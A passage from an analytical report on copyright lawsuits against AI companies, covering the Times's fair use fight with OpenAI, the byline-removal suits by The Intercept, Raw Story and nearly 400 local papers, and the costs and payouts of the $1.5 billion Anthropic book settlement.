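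OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the Google Books case, in which the plaintiffs extracted 16% of a book and still lost. The federal appeals court above Stein held in 2015 that Google could scan whole books to make them searchable and show short snippets. It said that copyright doesn't protect against sales lost because readers got a fact from a snippet. Stein has to follow that court, so its ruling is probably the most dangerous precedent for the Times.

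The news plaintiffs answered on 23 October in a 76-page brief, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises. They say the purpose is not new, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news delivers news to readers, as their own sites do. They rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which made it harder to defend copying without a good reason when the copy serves much the same purpose as the original. The plaintiffs say the defendants had no such reason, because their own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn to generalise.

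They say the defendants have to prove there was no harm in existing or potential markets, and point out that other AI developers already pay for news. They also borrow an idea from Judge Vince Chhabria, who suggested in one of the California rulings in favor of AI companies that large amounts of cheap AI text could hurt the market for the original works even if it copied none of their wording. Their example is a company with four employees that runs 200 AI-written publications posing as local newsrooms and hobby sites.

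Both sides hired economists. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared people's web visits and found that starting to use ChatGPT made no difference to how often they visited the plaintiffs' sites. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts criticised his study but did none of their own. If so, the plaintiffs have taken a risk, because a judge who is unsure about the burden of proof might want some numbers from them.

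Axios reported that Microsoft made similar claims about its chatbot, Copilot. In their reply, the plaintiffs cite Microsoft's records, which they say show that people click through to news sites less often from Copilot than from an ordinary Bing search. The figures are blacked out in the public version of their brief, so the public can't judge how large the difference is.

Discovery did produce some frank messages. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". The Times needed an OpenAI executive to say this, and it would never have seen the message without suing. But the message doesn't settle the matter, because Turley was describing competition between products. OpenAI can accept that ChatGPT takes readers from news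 sites while arguing that it does so with facts, which nobody owns.

Much of the case therefore depends on which kinds of harm count. If Stein counts only the harm from copying the Times's wording, the logs favour OpenAI. If he also counts readers who got a summary instead, or licence fees that OpenAI never paid, the Times has a much better case. OpenAI notes that two-thirds of the Times articles were published before 1981, and says the Times cannot be losing many readers of old news to ChatGPT. That is a fair point about readers but a weaker one about licences, since an AI company might pay to train on a large archive.

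The Times may have a stronger case against a newer kind of copying, which lawyers call grounding. When someone asks ChatGPT about current events, it can search the web, fetch pages that look useful and write an answer from them. The articles are recent, and readers get the answer when they might otherwise have visited the Times's site.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT takes only facts from the pages and that it links to its sources. It says over 96% of the copies the plaintiffs complain about were just short snippets in Bing's search results. It also says that publishers who did not block its bot gave it permission. The plaintiffs reply that copyright owners do not have to opt out, and say they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

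### Support for OpenAI from outside the case

The US government sided with the defendants at the start of September, days before the summary judgment motions. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) called training "extraordinarily transformative" and said AI mattered to national security. It disputed Chhabria's theory of harm, arguing that by his logic Joan Didion would have owed Ernest Hemingway money for every piece she published, because she had taught herself to write by typing out his stories.

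The government also used Sulzberger's argument about resources against him. It says that if AI companies had to pay for training, only the richest could afford it, and the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies with large archives. It argues that small publishers would do better with cheap AI tools. The claim about archives is plausible, since a publisher with more articles generally has more to license. But the government doesn't estimate how much small publishers would gain from the tools or how much they lose by not being paid.

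The Department of Justice's support covered only training. The department accepted that ChatGPT's answers could raise separate problems if they reproduced articles. Stein does not have to follow the department's view.

Other supporters followed, and on 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs, including the government's, in a post that also made its "undeserved payday" accusation. The other filers included library associations, law professors, a venture capital firm and two former members of Congress. As Rijo pointed out, OpenAI's post mentioned no briefs on the publishers' side. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had asked a day earlier to file a brief supporting neither party. Wikimedia thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

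OpenAI also challenged a key study that the plaintiffs cited. In September, it told the court that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study without disclosing that they had done so. OpenAI says the court granted its motion in October and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. It does not say whether the news publishers or the book authors paid for it.

### What the Times has so far, and what it still has to pay for

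The Times still has its main claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft directly infringed its copyright. It also has evidence it could not have got without suing, and a good chance of shaping the law on AI training. Other publishers will get some of these benefits for free, because they can read the unsealed documents and a ruling for the Times would help them in their own negotiations. But much of the evidence remains under seal, and anyone who waits for the result may run into copyright's three-year limit on suing.

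*Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported in March that the last summary judgment briefs were due on 6 November 2026 and that no hearing date had been set. As of 25 November, OpenAI's timeline still listed no fair use ruling. Axios expected Stein to decide in the coming months whether some or all of the case should go to trial in 2027.

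A trial would probably cost more than any stage so far. The Times would need lawyers in court full time and its experts there to explain their tests to a jury, and it might have to argue over millions of articles that failed the matching test. Even without a trial, each extra year would cost the Times about $15 million at the recent pace of just under $4 million a quarter.

Whoever loses will almost certainly appeal. An appeal costs much less than a trial, because neither side gathers new evidence, but it can delay payment of any damages for years. In 2005, the Authors Guild sued Google over its book scanning, and it lost in the appeals court in 2015.

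The Times is also paying for its suit against Perplexity, in which it claims copyright and trademark infringement. It can reuse much of its legal research there, but not most of the evidence, because Perplexity has its own systems and logs, which the Times will have to request separately. A ruling on grounding in the OpenAI case could help or hurt the Times in this suit, because Perplexity's main product is an AI search engine.

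## Small newsrooms and local papers that could not pay for a suit alone

Few news organisations could pay the Times's legal bill, as Sulzberger said, but hundreds of small outlets have sued OpenAI anyway. Some found lawyers who would probably wait for payment, some shared the work with richer plaintiffs, and some filed later and let the Times litigate first. These approaches cost much less than the Times's suit, but many of the outlets are in a weaker legal position because they can bring only one kind of claim, which is harder to prove than infringement.

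### Suing over missing bylines

On 28 February 2024, two months after the Times sued, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in the same Manhattan court. The Intercept, a nonprofit investigative site, had just laid off 15 people, nearly half of its editorial staff. Raw Story and AlterNet are progressive news sites owned by John Byrne. Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024) reports that Byrne first thought a suit might be possible when he saw the Times's, but a small publisher could not afford to copy its approach.

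Copyright registration was a large part of the expense. Print newspapers could register a month of issues for one fee, while online outlets generally had to pay $65 per article. Raw Story and AlterNet together have over 56,000 entries in WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI built to train GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If each entry is a separate article, registering them all would have cost about $3.6 million.

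The Copyright Office's group registration for news websites became available that July. Registering fifteen years of articles at $95 for each month's worth would have cost only $17,100. But OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019, so registering old articles now would be too late to qualify for statutory damages for the copying done to train it.

So the three outlets sued under section 1202 of the copyright statute, the DMCA's rule against removing copyright information, which doesn't require owners to register their work. They alleged that OpenAI had stripped titles, authors' names, copyright notices and terms of use from their articles before training on them.

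The damages are also generous, ranging from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If each article counted as one violation, the small-town paper with 500 copied articles could claim at least $1.25 million without having registered any of them. That is over three times the minimum it would get for infringement if it had registered them all properly.

The difficulty is that the publisher has to show what OpenAI intended and what it knew or had reason to know, neither of which ordinary infringement requires. According to Baird Holm's *OpenAI Gets Copyright Suit Dismissed*, the removal must be intentional, and whoever did it must have had reasonable grounds to know that it would help someone infringe or help hide an infringement.

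The publishers' best evidence is OpenAI's description of how it built WebText. OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract the main text from web pages. Dragnet's creators wrote that the goal of such software was to separate an article from menus, advertising and "copyright notices and the like". A group of local papers later quoted that passage in Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026). PayAuthors reported that the news plaintiffs made a similar argument to Stein in October. OpenAI can answer that it just wanted clean text, and that a copyright notice at the foot of a page was clutter, like a menu.

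A publisher can sue under section 1202 without having registered its articles, but fair use can still defeat the claim. If training on the articles was fair use, removing the bylines probably didn't conceal any infringement. Judge Chhabria rejected the book authors' section 1202 claim against Meta for that reason in 2025. The Intercept could therefore lose its case on fair use, as the Times could.

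### Who pays The Intercept's and Raw Story's lawyers

All three outlets hired Loevy & Loevy, a civil rights firm with a long record of winning cases over police brutality and wrongful convictions. Matt Topic, one of the lead lawyers, declined to discuss the terms with Nieman Lab, but said the firm was "accustomed to doing cases on a contingency basis" and that many of his clients could not pay upfront. The firm is therefore probably working for a share of any winnings. It also hired outside data scientists and AI experts.

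A firm like this is used to spending its own money for years on clients who cannot pay, in the hope of a large award. At $2,500 for each of the 56,000 entries, Raw Story and AlterNet could claim $140 million, and a one-third fee would be about $47 million. Even if the firm put its chance of winning at one in five, the expected fee would be over $9 million. The real odds may be worse, and a court might count far fewer violations, but the potential fee is large enough to explain why a firm would take the case.

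Raw Story and AlterNet had a news partnership with Microsoft, so they did not sue it, according to Fortune (2024). The Intercept sued both OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Two judges and an appeal

The two suits relied on the same law and very similar facts, and they went to different judges in the same courthouse.

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's suit on 7 November 2024. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury of a kind that courts have traditionally recognised. McMahon found that the outlets had not shown any harm from missing author information in OpenAI's training data (Law360, 2024, *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*). Readers never see that data, so a missing byline there does no obvious damage unless ChatGPT reproduces the article without it. She thought the outlets' real grievance was that OpenAI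 had used their work without paying, which section 1202 doesn't cover (Levi and Broitman, 2024, *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases*).

Two weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff let part of The Intercept's suit go ahead. Explaining his decision in February 2025, he compared the injury to "property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc*, 2025). In his view, violating the new right Congress had given publishers caused a kind of harm that courts had long recognized.

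Judge Rakoff found only one of The Intercept's allegations plausible, the one about ChatGPT "regurgitating" its articles (Keckley, 2025, *The Intercept's IP Claim Against OpenAI Holds Up, Judge Says*). He dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had distributed the articles without their copyright information (Reuters, 2025, *OpenAI must face part of Intercept lawsuit over AI training*). He also dismissed every claim against Microsoft with prejudice, so The Intercept cannot bring them again (Rakoff, 2025, *Opinion and Order*).

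Raw Story's lawsuit shows the risk of bringing only one claim. It had no other claim to pursue after Judge McMahon dismissed the one it brought under the DMCA, whereas the Times still had its main case after Judge Stein dismissed its DMCA claims in 2025.

After the cases were consolidated, Raw Story and AlterNet asked Stein to reopen their case. They pointed out that they were the only plaintiffs in the litigation whose claims of this kind had failed for lack of injury. Stein accepted that McMahon's ruling was inconsistent with his own in the Times's case, but he refused the request in June 2025. Loeb & Loeb explained that he did so because an inconsistency was not enough to reopen a final judgment and the outlets could appeal.

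The outlets appealed, and on 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above both judges, overturned the dismissal (McDermott, 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The court voted 2–1 and decided only that the outlets had plausibly alleged a real injury (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*).

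Raw Story and AlterNet needed almost three years to establish that they were allowed to sue. In that time, the other news plaintiffs obtained OpenAI's training data and 108 million ChatGPT logs, and asked for summary judgment. Raw Story's lawyers also represent The Intercept, so they have seen much of this evidence, but confidentiality rules may limit how they can reuse it. If their firm is working on contingency, it has earned nothing from either case so far.

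### The Center for Investigative Reporting

The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit that publishes the magazine Mother Jones, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2024, also represented by Loevy & Loevy. Because Mother Jones appears in print, the Center could register whole issues cheaply, and it sued for infringement as well as under section 1202.

In his April 2025 opinion, Stein found that the Center and the Daily News papers had properly stated section 1202 claims against OpenAI for removing copyright information, but that the Times had not (Southern District of New York, 2025).

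The section 1202 claim may be worth more to the Center than its infringement claim. Mother Jones comes out six times a year, so if Stein counts each issue as one work, ten years of the magazine would be about 60 works, worth $45,000 at the minimum rate for infringement. The section 1202 minimum for just 60 articles would be $150,000.

### What the Daily News papers save by sharing

The New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 30 April 2024. All eight belong to the investment firm Alden Global Capital (Axios, *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement*, 2024), so they are not poor in the way The Intercept is. Alden is known for cutting costs hard at its newspapers, which suggests that it expects the suit to pay for itself. Unlike the Times, Alden, a private company, doesn't publish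 its legal bills.

Rothwell Figg, one of the two firms that signed the Times's original complaint, also represents the Daily News papers. A lawyer who learns how OpenAI builds its datasets while working for one client does not have to learn it again for the other.

Sharing costs saves the most on evidence that is the same for every plaintiff, such as OpenAI's training data and logs. If the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis had split the cost of their 250 million test prompts equally, each would have paid under $600,000, even if the total was $1.7 million, the highest plausible figure. The news plaintiffs also share the cost of arguing about fair use by filing joint briefs.

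Publishers can't share other costs. Each one has to prove that it owns its articles, hand over its traffic and revenue figures, and prepare its staff to testify. Microsoft asked Stein to combine the Times and Daily News cases because their allegations were "nearly identical", but it also wanted more time to collect evidence from the eight newspapers, according to MediaPost's *Hand In Hand*. A small newsroom has fewer records to search, but it may not have any staff to do the work.

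Consolidation saves the defendants money too. In its *Transfer Order* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation said that joining the suits would make them more convenient for the parties and witnesses. OpenAI had asked for consolidation, without which it would have had to produce witnesses and data separately in about a dozen suits. Small plaintiffs can't outspend OpenAI, but they could have gained leverage from the burden of so many separate suits, and consolidation took most of that leverage away.

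### The suit by nearly 400 local papers

On 24 June 2026, 35 publishers with nearly 400 newspapers in 33 states sued OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. Their law firm called them the largest coalition of local newspaper publishers ever assembled (Insider NJ, 2026, *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft*).

The 35 publishers vary widely in size. The largest, The Ogden Newspapers, employs about 1,400 people and publishes in 17 states. The smallest, which publishes The Rye Record in the suburbs of New York City, employs three. Of the 34 that gave a headcount, half have 51 employees or fewer. Split equally among the 35, the Times's $28.3 million bill would be about $800,000 each, far more than The Rye Record could pay.

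Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey who founded Platkin LLP earlier in 2026. This is the firm's first suit over AI training, according to Copyhype (2026). The complaint names five of the firm's lawyers. Platkin said the publishers were mostly "mom-and-pop operations" that were "not at the table" when AI companies made deals with large news organisations (Dudley, 2026, *Local newspapers' AI lawsuit is a righteous battle*).

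The publishers do not say in their complaint how they pay Platkin's firm. A contingency fee seems likely, because a newspaper with three or six employees probably could not pay by the hour. The potential damages could justify such a fee. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of their articles, and damages under section 1202 for even 100,000 would be at least $250 million.

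Only five of the 35 are suing for infringement:

- Arkansas Democrat-Gazette
- Concord Publishing House, which owns the Southeast Missourian
- H.S. Gere & Sons, which owns the Daily Hampshire Gazette in Massachusetts
- The New Mexican
- Newspapers of New Hampshire, which owns the Concord Monitor

The other 30 rely entirely on section 1202. They brought that claim only against OpenAI, so they are seeking nothing from Microsoft. The publishers have reserved the right to add more registered works later.

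Unlike The Intercept, these are mostly print newspapers, which could already have registered their issues in bulk. The website route would currently cost a single paper $1,140 a year. CherryRoad Media, which has about 300 employees and 102 titles, would pay roughly $116,000. The cost may have put off the larger groups, but many small papers probably saw no reason to register, because nobody was copying their entire archives until a few years ago.

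Registering everything now would also leave gaps, because group registration covers only work the publisher owns. The New York Amsterdam News has 18 full-time employees and about 46 regular freelancers, so it may not own everything it publishes.

### How strong the local papers' evidence is

The publishers spent very little to build their case. A consultant working for their lawyers searched two public datasets that resemble what OpenAI trained on. The larger is C4, a cleaned-up part of a 2019 copy of the web. The publishers' figures for C4 add up to about 129 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than half of them from Ogden's sites.

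The five publishers suing for infringement have 7.6 million of those tokens, or about 6%, so nearly all the text the consultant found in C4 belongs to publishers who can sue only under section 1202. The New Mexican has 334 tokens in C4, less than one normal article, though the other dataset contains nearly 15,000 more.

The publishers argue that OpenAI's models would have repeated local papers' articles, citing experiments in which the Times, the Daily News papers and others got the same models to repeat long passages from their own articles. The publishers say they can't test this themselves because OpenAI has since withdrawn public access to those versions of ChatGPT.

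The local papers do benefit from the earlier suits in this way, but it is a weak substitute for an example of ChatGPT copying their own articles. Regurgitation was the only part of The Intercept's case that Rakoff found plausible. The news plaintiffs and OpenAI's experts have since found very few copies in real conversations, and most of the articles in those searches came from much larger papers. The local papers may never find a user who asked ChatGPT for a word-for-word copy of their coverage, such as a report on the school board in Sheldon, Iowa.

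Microsoft said that the local papers' claims resemble those in earlier suits and "lack merit".

These publishers paid nothing for Raw Story's appeal, but the Second Circuit's ruling in the case helps them greatly. If the court had upheld Judge McMahon's decision, OpenAI would have had a strong argument for dismissing the claims of all 30 publishers that depend on section 1202.

### Filing late and waiting

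Stein has kept most of the newer suits from becoming expensive. In November 2025, nine more publishers owned or managed by MediaNews Group, Alden's newspaper company, sued OpenAI and Microsoft (CJR, 2025, *Lawsuit or License?*). Stein asked them why he should not pause their suit until he had ruled on summary judgment in the cases brought by the Times, the Daily News papers, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting (*Order*, 2025). They agreed to wait, as did U.S. News & World Report (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025, *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits*). Eight other Alden papers are paying to litigate the main case.

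The local papers got the same question on 29 June 2026, five days after they sued (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge*).

| Plaintiffs | Sued | Claims | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | February 2024 | Section 1202 | Waiting for a summary judgment ruling |
| Raw Story and AlterNet | February 2024 | Section 1202 | Going back to the trial court after winning their appeal |
| Daily News and seven sister papers | April 2024 | Infringement, section 1202 and others | Waiting for a summary judgment ruling |
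| Center for Investigative Reporting | June 2024 | Infringement and section 1202 | Waiting for a summary judgment ruling |
| Nine MediaNews Group publishers | November 2025 | Infringement and others | Agreed in December 2025 to wait |
| 35 local publishers | June 2026 | Section 1202, plus infringement for five | Asked in June 2026 why their suit should not wait |

A paused suit costs very little. Filing one costs $405, less than $12 for each of the 35 local publishers, plus the lawyers' time to research and write the complaint. There is then no discovery to pay for until the judge lifts the pause. By then he will probably have decided whether training was fair use, and the publishers will know whether their claims are worth pursuing.

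The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 4 September 2026, the same day the two sides in the main case asked for summary judgment. Suits by WikiHow and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil helped take the number of publisher cases past a dozen, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*.

These late filers benefit from the Times's spending because they can copy the parts of its complaint that survived and rely on the rulings it won. But they have no say in how the Times and the other lead plaintiffs argue fair use. A loss in the main case would not formally bind publishers outside it, but the same judge would hear their cases next, and they would have to give him a good reason to decide differently.

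The lead plaintiffs could also settle. If OpenAI paid the Times and the Daily News papers before Stein ruled, the local papers would have no precedent, and most of the evidence might stay under seal. They would have to pay for discovery themselves or accept whatever OpenAI offered.

Evidence also disappears while small papers wait. OpenAI has withdrawn the older models, and since October 2025 it has mostly been free to delete new ChatGPT logs again. Joining the main case late solves only part of the problem. Ziff Davis sued in April 2025 and became one of the lead news plaintiffs, but Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, put its claims about OpenAI's newer models on hold because those models were not yet part of the litigation.

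### The three-year limit

The greatest risk is waiting to sue. Copyright owners have three years to file, and the Times's case does not pause that deadline for anyone else, though a class action can for the people it covers. A publisher that wants to see how the Times's case turns out can protect its own claims by filing a suit and then agreeing to pause it.

In New York's federal courts, the three years to sue usually run from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the older claims of the Times, the Daily News papers and the Center as too late. He refused, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Dismiss Copyright Suit By Newspapers Against OpenAI, Microsoft*, but those plaintiffs had all sued within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

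ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is one date when publishers arguably should have started asking questions. The nine MediaNews Group publishers sued on 26 November 2025, four days before the launch's third anniversary, and the timing is probably not a coincidence. The local papers sued seven months after that anniversary.

The local papers say OpenAI's secrecy made it practically impossible to find out what the company had copied. OpenAI stopped publishing much detail about its training data after 2020. But the papers' best evidence comes from datasets that have been public since about 2019, and OpenAI can ask why nobody searched them earlier. The publishers can reply that searching them is a lot to expect of a newspaper with six employees in Mountain Home, Idaho.

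Publishers will find it much harder to claim they did not know about the copying after 27 December 2023, when the Times's suit made headlines around the world. If a judge treats that date as the latest reasonable start of the three-year limit, a publisher has until 27 December 2026 to sue over the original copying. After that it could still sue over more recent copying, because each new infringement has its own three-year limit. That would cover articles that OpenAI used to train later models or fetched to answer questions about the news, but it could leave out most of what went into the first versions of ChatGPT.

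## The book authors' class action against Anthropic

In late November 2026, authors began receiving their shares of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot. In August 2024, eight months after the Times sued OpenAI, three writers had sued Anthropic on behalf of a class that came to cover nearly half a million books. Their lawyers advanced the costs. Most novelists, like small newspapers, cannot afford a $20 million lawsuit, so the settlement is the best evidence that people without Sulzberger's resources can enforce a copyright against an AI company. But the authors' success depended on circumstances that are rare in the news business.

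### How three writers came to sue for half a million books

The law firm Susman Godfrey, which also represents the Times, was already working on a class action for authors against OpenAI. Its partner Justin Nelson recalled in *Litigator of the Week* (2025) that the Anthropic case began in mid-2024, when a news story revealed that the company had used the pirated dataset Books3. Authors had been contacting the firm about the OpenAI suit, so it had willing plaintiffs and had presumably done much of the legal research.

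The plaintiffs were the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. During discovery, their lawyers found that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate sites, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), in addition to Books3.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired books from pirate sites (AP, 2026). An AI company could therefore buy a book and train on it, but fair use did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. The authors lost the argument over training, which is the one the Times most needs to win, but they still had a very valuable claim over the pirated books.

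That summer Alsup certified a class of copyright owners. A book qualified if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication, so every owner in the class could claim statutory damages.

The two sides settled in August 2025, a year after the suit began. Alsup gave provisional approval in September, telling the lawyers "I don't see how you can get a better deal", according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). He then retired, and his successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*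 (2026). It was the first settlement among dozens of AI copyright suits, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

### Why Anthropic paid so much

An author suing over one book could have won at most $150,000 from Anthropic. The class action covered 482,460 books, so Anthropic could have owed between $362 million, at the statutory minimum of $750 per book, and $72 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement. The settlement is about four times the minimum total and 2% of the maximum.

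Anthropic could still have won. It had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the decision to certify the class. Without the class, Anthropic would have faced only three authors' claims. Courts have also warned that huge statutory damages for a large class may violate the defendant's right to due process, so a verdict of many billions might not have been upheld. But even a small chance of owing $72 billion gave Anthropic good reason to settle for $1.5 billion.

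The settlement did not set a price for using books to train models. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not used either pirate library to train any model it released commercially. Class members gave up their claims over past training, which Alsup had already rejected. They kept their claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files.

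### What the lawyers spent and earned

Susman Godfrey and a second firm, Lieff Cabraser, ran the case entirely on contingency, according to Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants*. They spent $2.6 million of their own money on expenses such as experts, mediation and filing fees. They had worked 22,491 hours by 1 December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027. Their rates ranged from $550 to $2,250 an hour.

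The firms first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsel file motion for attorneys fees* (2025). They later cut the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. Judges in the Ninth Circuit normally start from 25%, but she thought a percentage would give the lawyers a windfall on a fund this large. Instead, she multiplied the $27.1 million value of their hours, including hours they still expected to work, by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing.

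The lawyers had hired a Harvard professor to defend their $300 million fee request. Rubenstein (2025), in *Declaration of William B. Rubenstein*, praised the "remarkable efficiency" with which they had won so much in so few hours. The judge replied, in effect, that they should be paid for fewer hours because they had worked efficiently.

The table shows how the fund, excluding interest, divides among the 440,490 claimed books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the calculation behind the last row.

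| | Total ($m) | Per claimed book |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | 1,500.0 | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | 101.6 | $231 |
| Lawyers' expenses | 2.6 | $6 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | 18.2 | $41 |
| Awards to the three plaintiffs ($15,000 each) | 0.05 | $0.10 |
| Left for copyright owners | 1,377.5 | $3,127 |

An author who sued alone would have had to spend millions of dollars to pursue a claim worth a few thousand. In the class action, the lawyers' fees came to $231 per book, and the copyright owner would have paid nothing if the case had failed.

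The authors' lawyers had $2.6 million in expenses, but the Times's figure presumably includes legal fees too, so a fairer comparison adds the value of the authors' lawyers' time. At their average rate of about $790 an hour, their work up to December 2025 was worth about $18 million, so a client paying by the hour would have owed around $20 million in total. The Times had spent $24.1 million by the end of that year. Its case had run for two years by then, while the authors' lawyers had worked for about 16 months, so suing Anthropic was no cheaper per month.

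The authors' lawyers could take that risk because of what they stood to earn. A firm that gets 3.75 times its normal fees for winning a case can lose two similar ones and still earn more than its normal fees for all three.

### Who has received the money

The settlement administrator reached about 506,000 potential class members, and copyright owners filed claims for 91.3% of the books. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website said the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November 2026 and cover about 70% of each award. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these first payments came to $2,203.56 a book and that at least one novelist confirmed receiving hers. Anthropic must pay its last $450 million, plus interest, by about 19 December, because its stock market listing in November brought the deadline forward.

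Many authors will get only half of the $3,127, because the default is an equal split with the publisher if the publishing contract is still in force. Writer Beware estimated that Bloomsbury's 14,087 titles on the list are worth about $21 million to the company, which did not have to sue. That is roughly what the Times had spent on its suit by September 2025.

### Objections to the settlement

Some class members called the payments a "pittance", comparing about $3,000 with the $150,000 maximum (Ars Technica, *Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval*, 2026). Others told NPR the payments were small compensation for the continuing threat from AI companies (Veltman, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026). Martínez-Olguín replied that courts most often award $750 a work in copyright cases, and that the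 authors could have lost at trial or on appeal and received nothing.

Only 350 owners, with 1,802 books between them, validly opted out of the settlement in time. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware. If those plaintiffs win much more than $3,000 a book, the objectors will have a better argument than they had in July.

The registration rule caused more resentment. The authors had accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books, and only about 7% of that number made the list. Some of the rest were presumably duplicates or foreign books, but many authors got nothing for their books because nobody had registered them. Writer Beware quoted an author whose publisher had failed to register three books and would now collect half the money for the two it did register.

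The court responded that owners of unlisted books had given up nothing and could still sue. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) noted that the most substantial objections came from these owners, whom the judge declined to hear because they were not in the class. Without timely copyright registration, however, their right to sue has little practical value.

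One class member wanted the judge to force a trial. Other copyright owners would have learned much more from a trial and an appeal than they can from a settlement. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether Alsup was right to certify the class, so the next group of owners will have to argue the point again. It also never reviewed his ruling that training is fair use, which OpenAI can keep citing to Judge Stein, though Stein is free to disagree with it.

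Martínez-Olguín said that some members' preference for a trial was no reason to reject a fair deal for the rest. That seems right. A lawyer for the class has a duty to its members, and $3,000 was more useful to most of them than a precedent, which could have gone against them.

The lawyers also fought over fees. Book publishers in the class had their own lawyers, from Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, who had signed an agreement with the lead firms. Bishop (2026), in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, said Alsup had found an undisclosed deal to share fees with the publishers' lawyers and was concerned that the lawyers had concealed it from the court. Only the two firms Alsup had appointed were eligible for payment. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, reported that the publishers' lawyers appealed in August 2026.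 Under the settlement agreement, an appeal about fees alone does not delay payments to the class, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers’ Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026).

### Could news publishers do the same?

The biggest difference is that Anthropic took the books from pirate sites, while AI companies have mostly collected news from pages that publishers put online themselves. A news class would have to persuade a judge that taking those pages was unlawful in itself, perhaps because the AI company got around a paywall or ignored a site's terms. Otherwise its case would depend on training and on what chatbots write, and if the judge found those to be fair use, the class would have no piracy claim left to settle. The closest parallel in the OpenAI case is the archive of 1.8 million Times articles that came with a non-commercial licence, but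 a claim over that archive would help only the Times.

The authors also had a list of books with catalogue numbers, which the lawyers could match to registration records and then to owners. (The final class definition does not include Books3, the collection that prompted the suit.) News articles have no such numbers, and the experts in the OpenAI case had to devise a matching test to find the articles. A news class might use web addresses instead, since the local papers' consultant counted how much text each site had contributed to public datasets. Ownership might be simpler than for books, because a newspaper generally owns what its staff write, though the class would have to exclude wire stories and freelance work.

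A registration requirement like the one in Alsup's class definition would probably exclude most of the publishers that need a class action. If a judge copied that definition, the 30 local publishers that are suing OpenAI only over missing bylines would get nothing.

The potential damages could be large enough to attract lawyers. Suppose a news case took as much of the lawyers' time as the authors' case did, worth $27.1 million, and the lawyers put their chance of winning at one in three. At the usual 25% fee, they would need a recovery of about $325 million to break even, or about 433,000 works at the $750 minimum. A thousand weekly newspapers publish 520,000 issues in ten years, so a case could reach that number even if the judge counted whole issues instead of articles. But the papers would have had to register those issues in time, and the AI company would have had to copy something from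 more than 80% of them.

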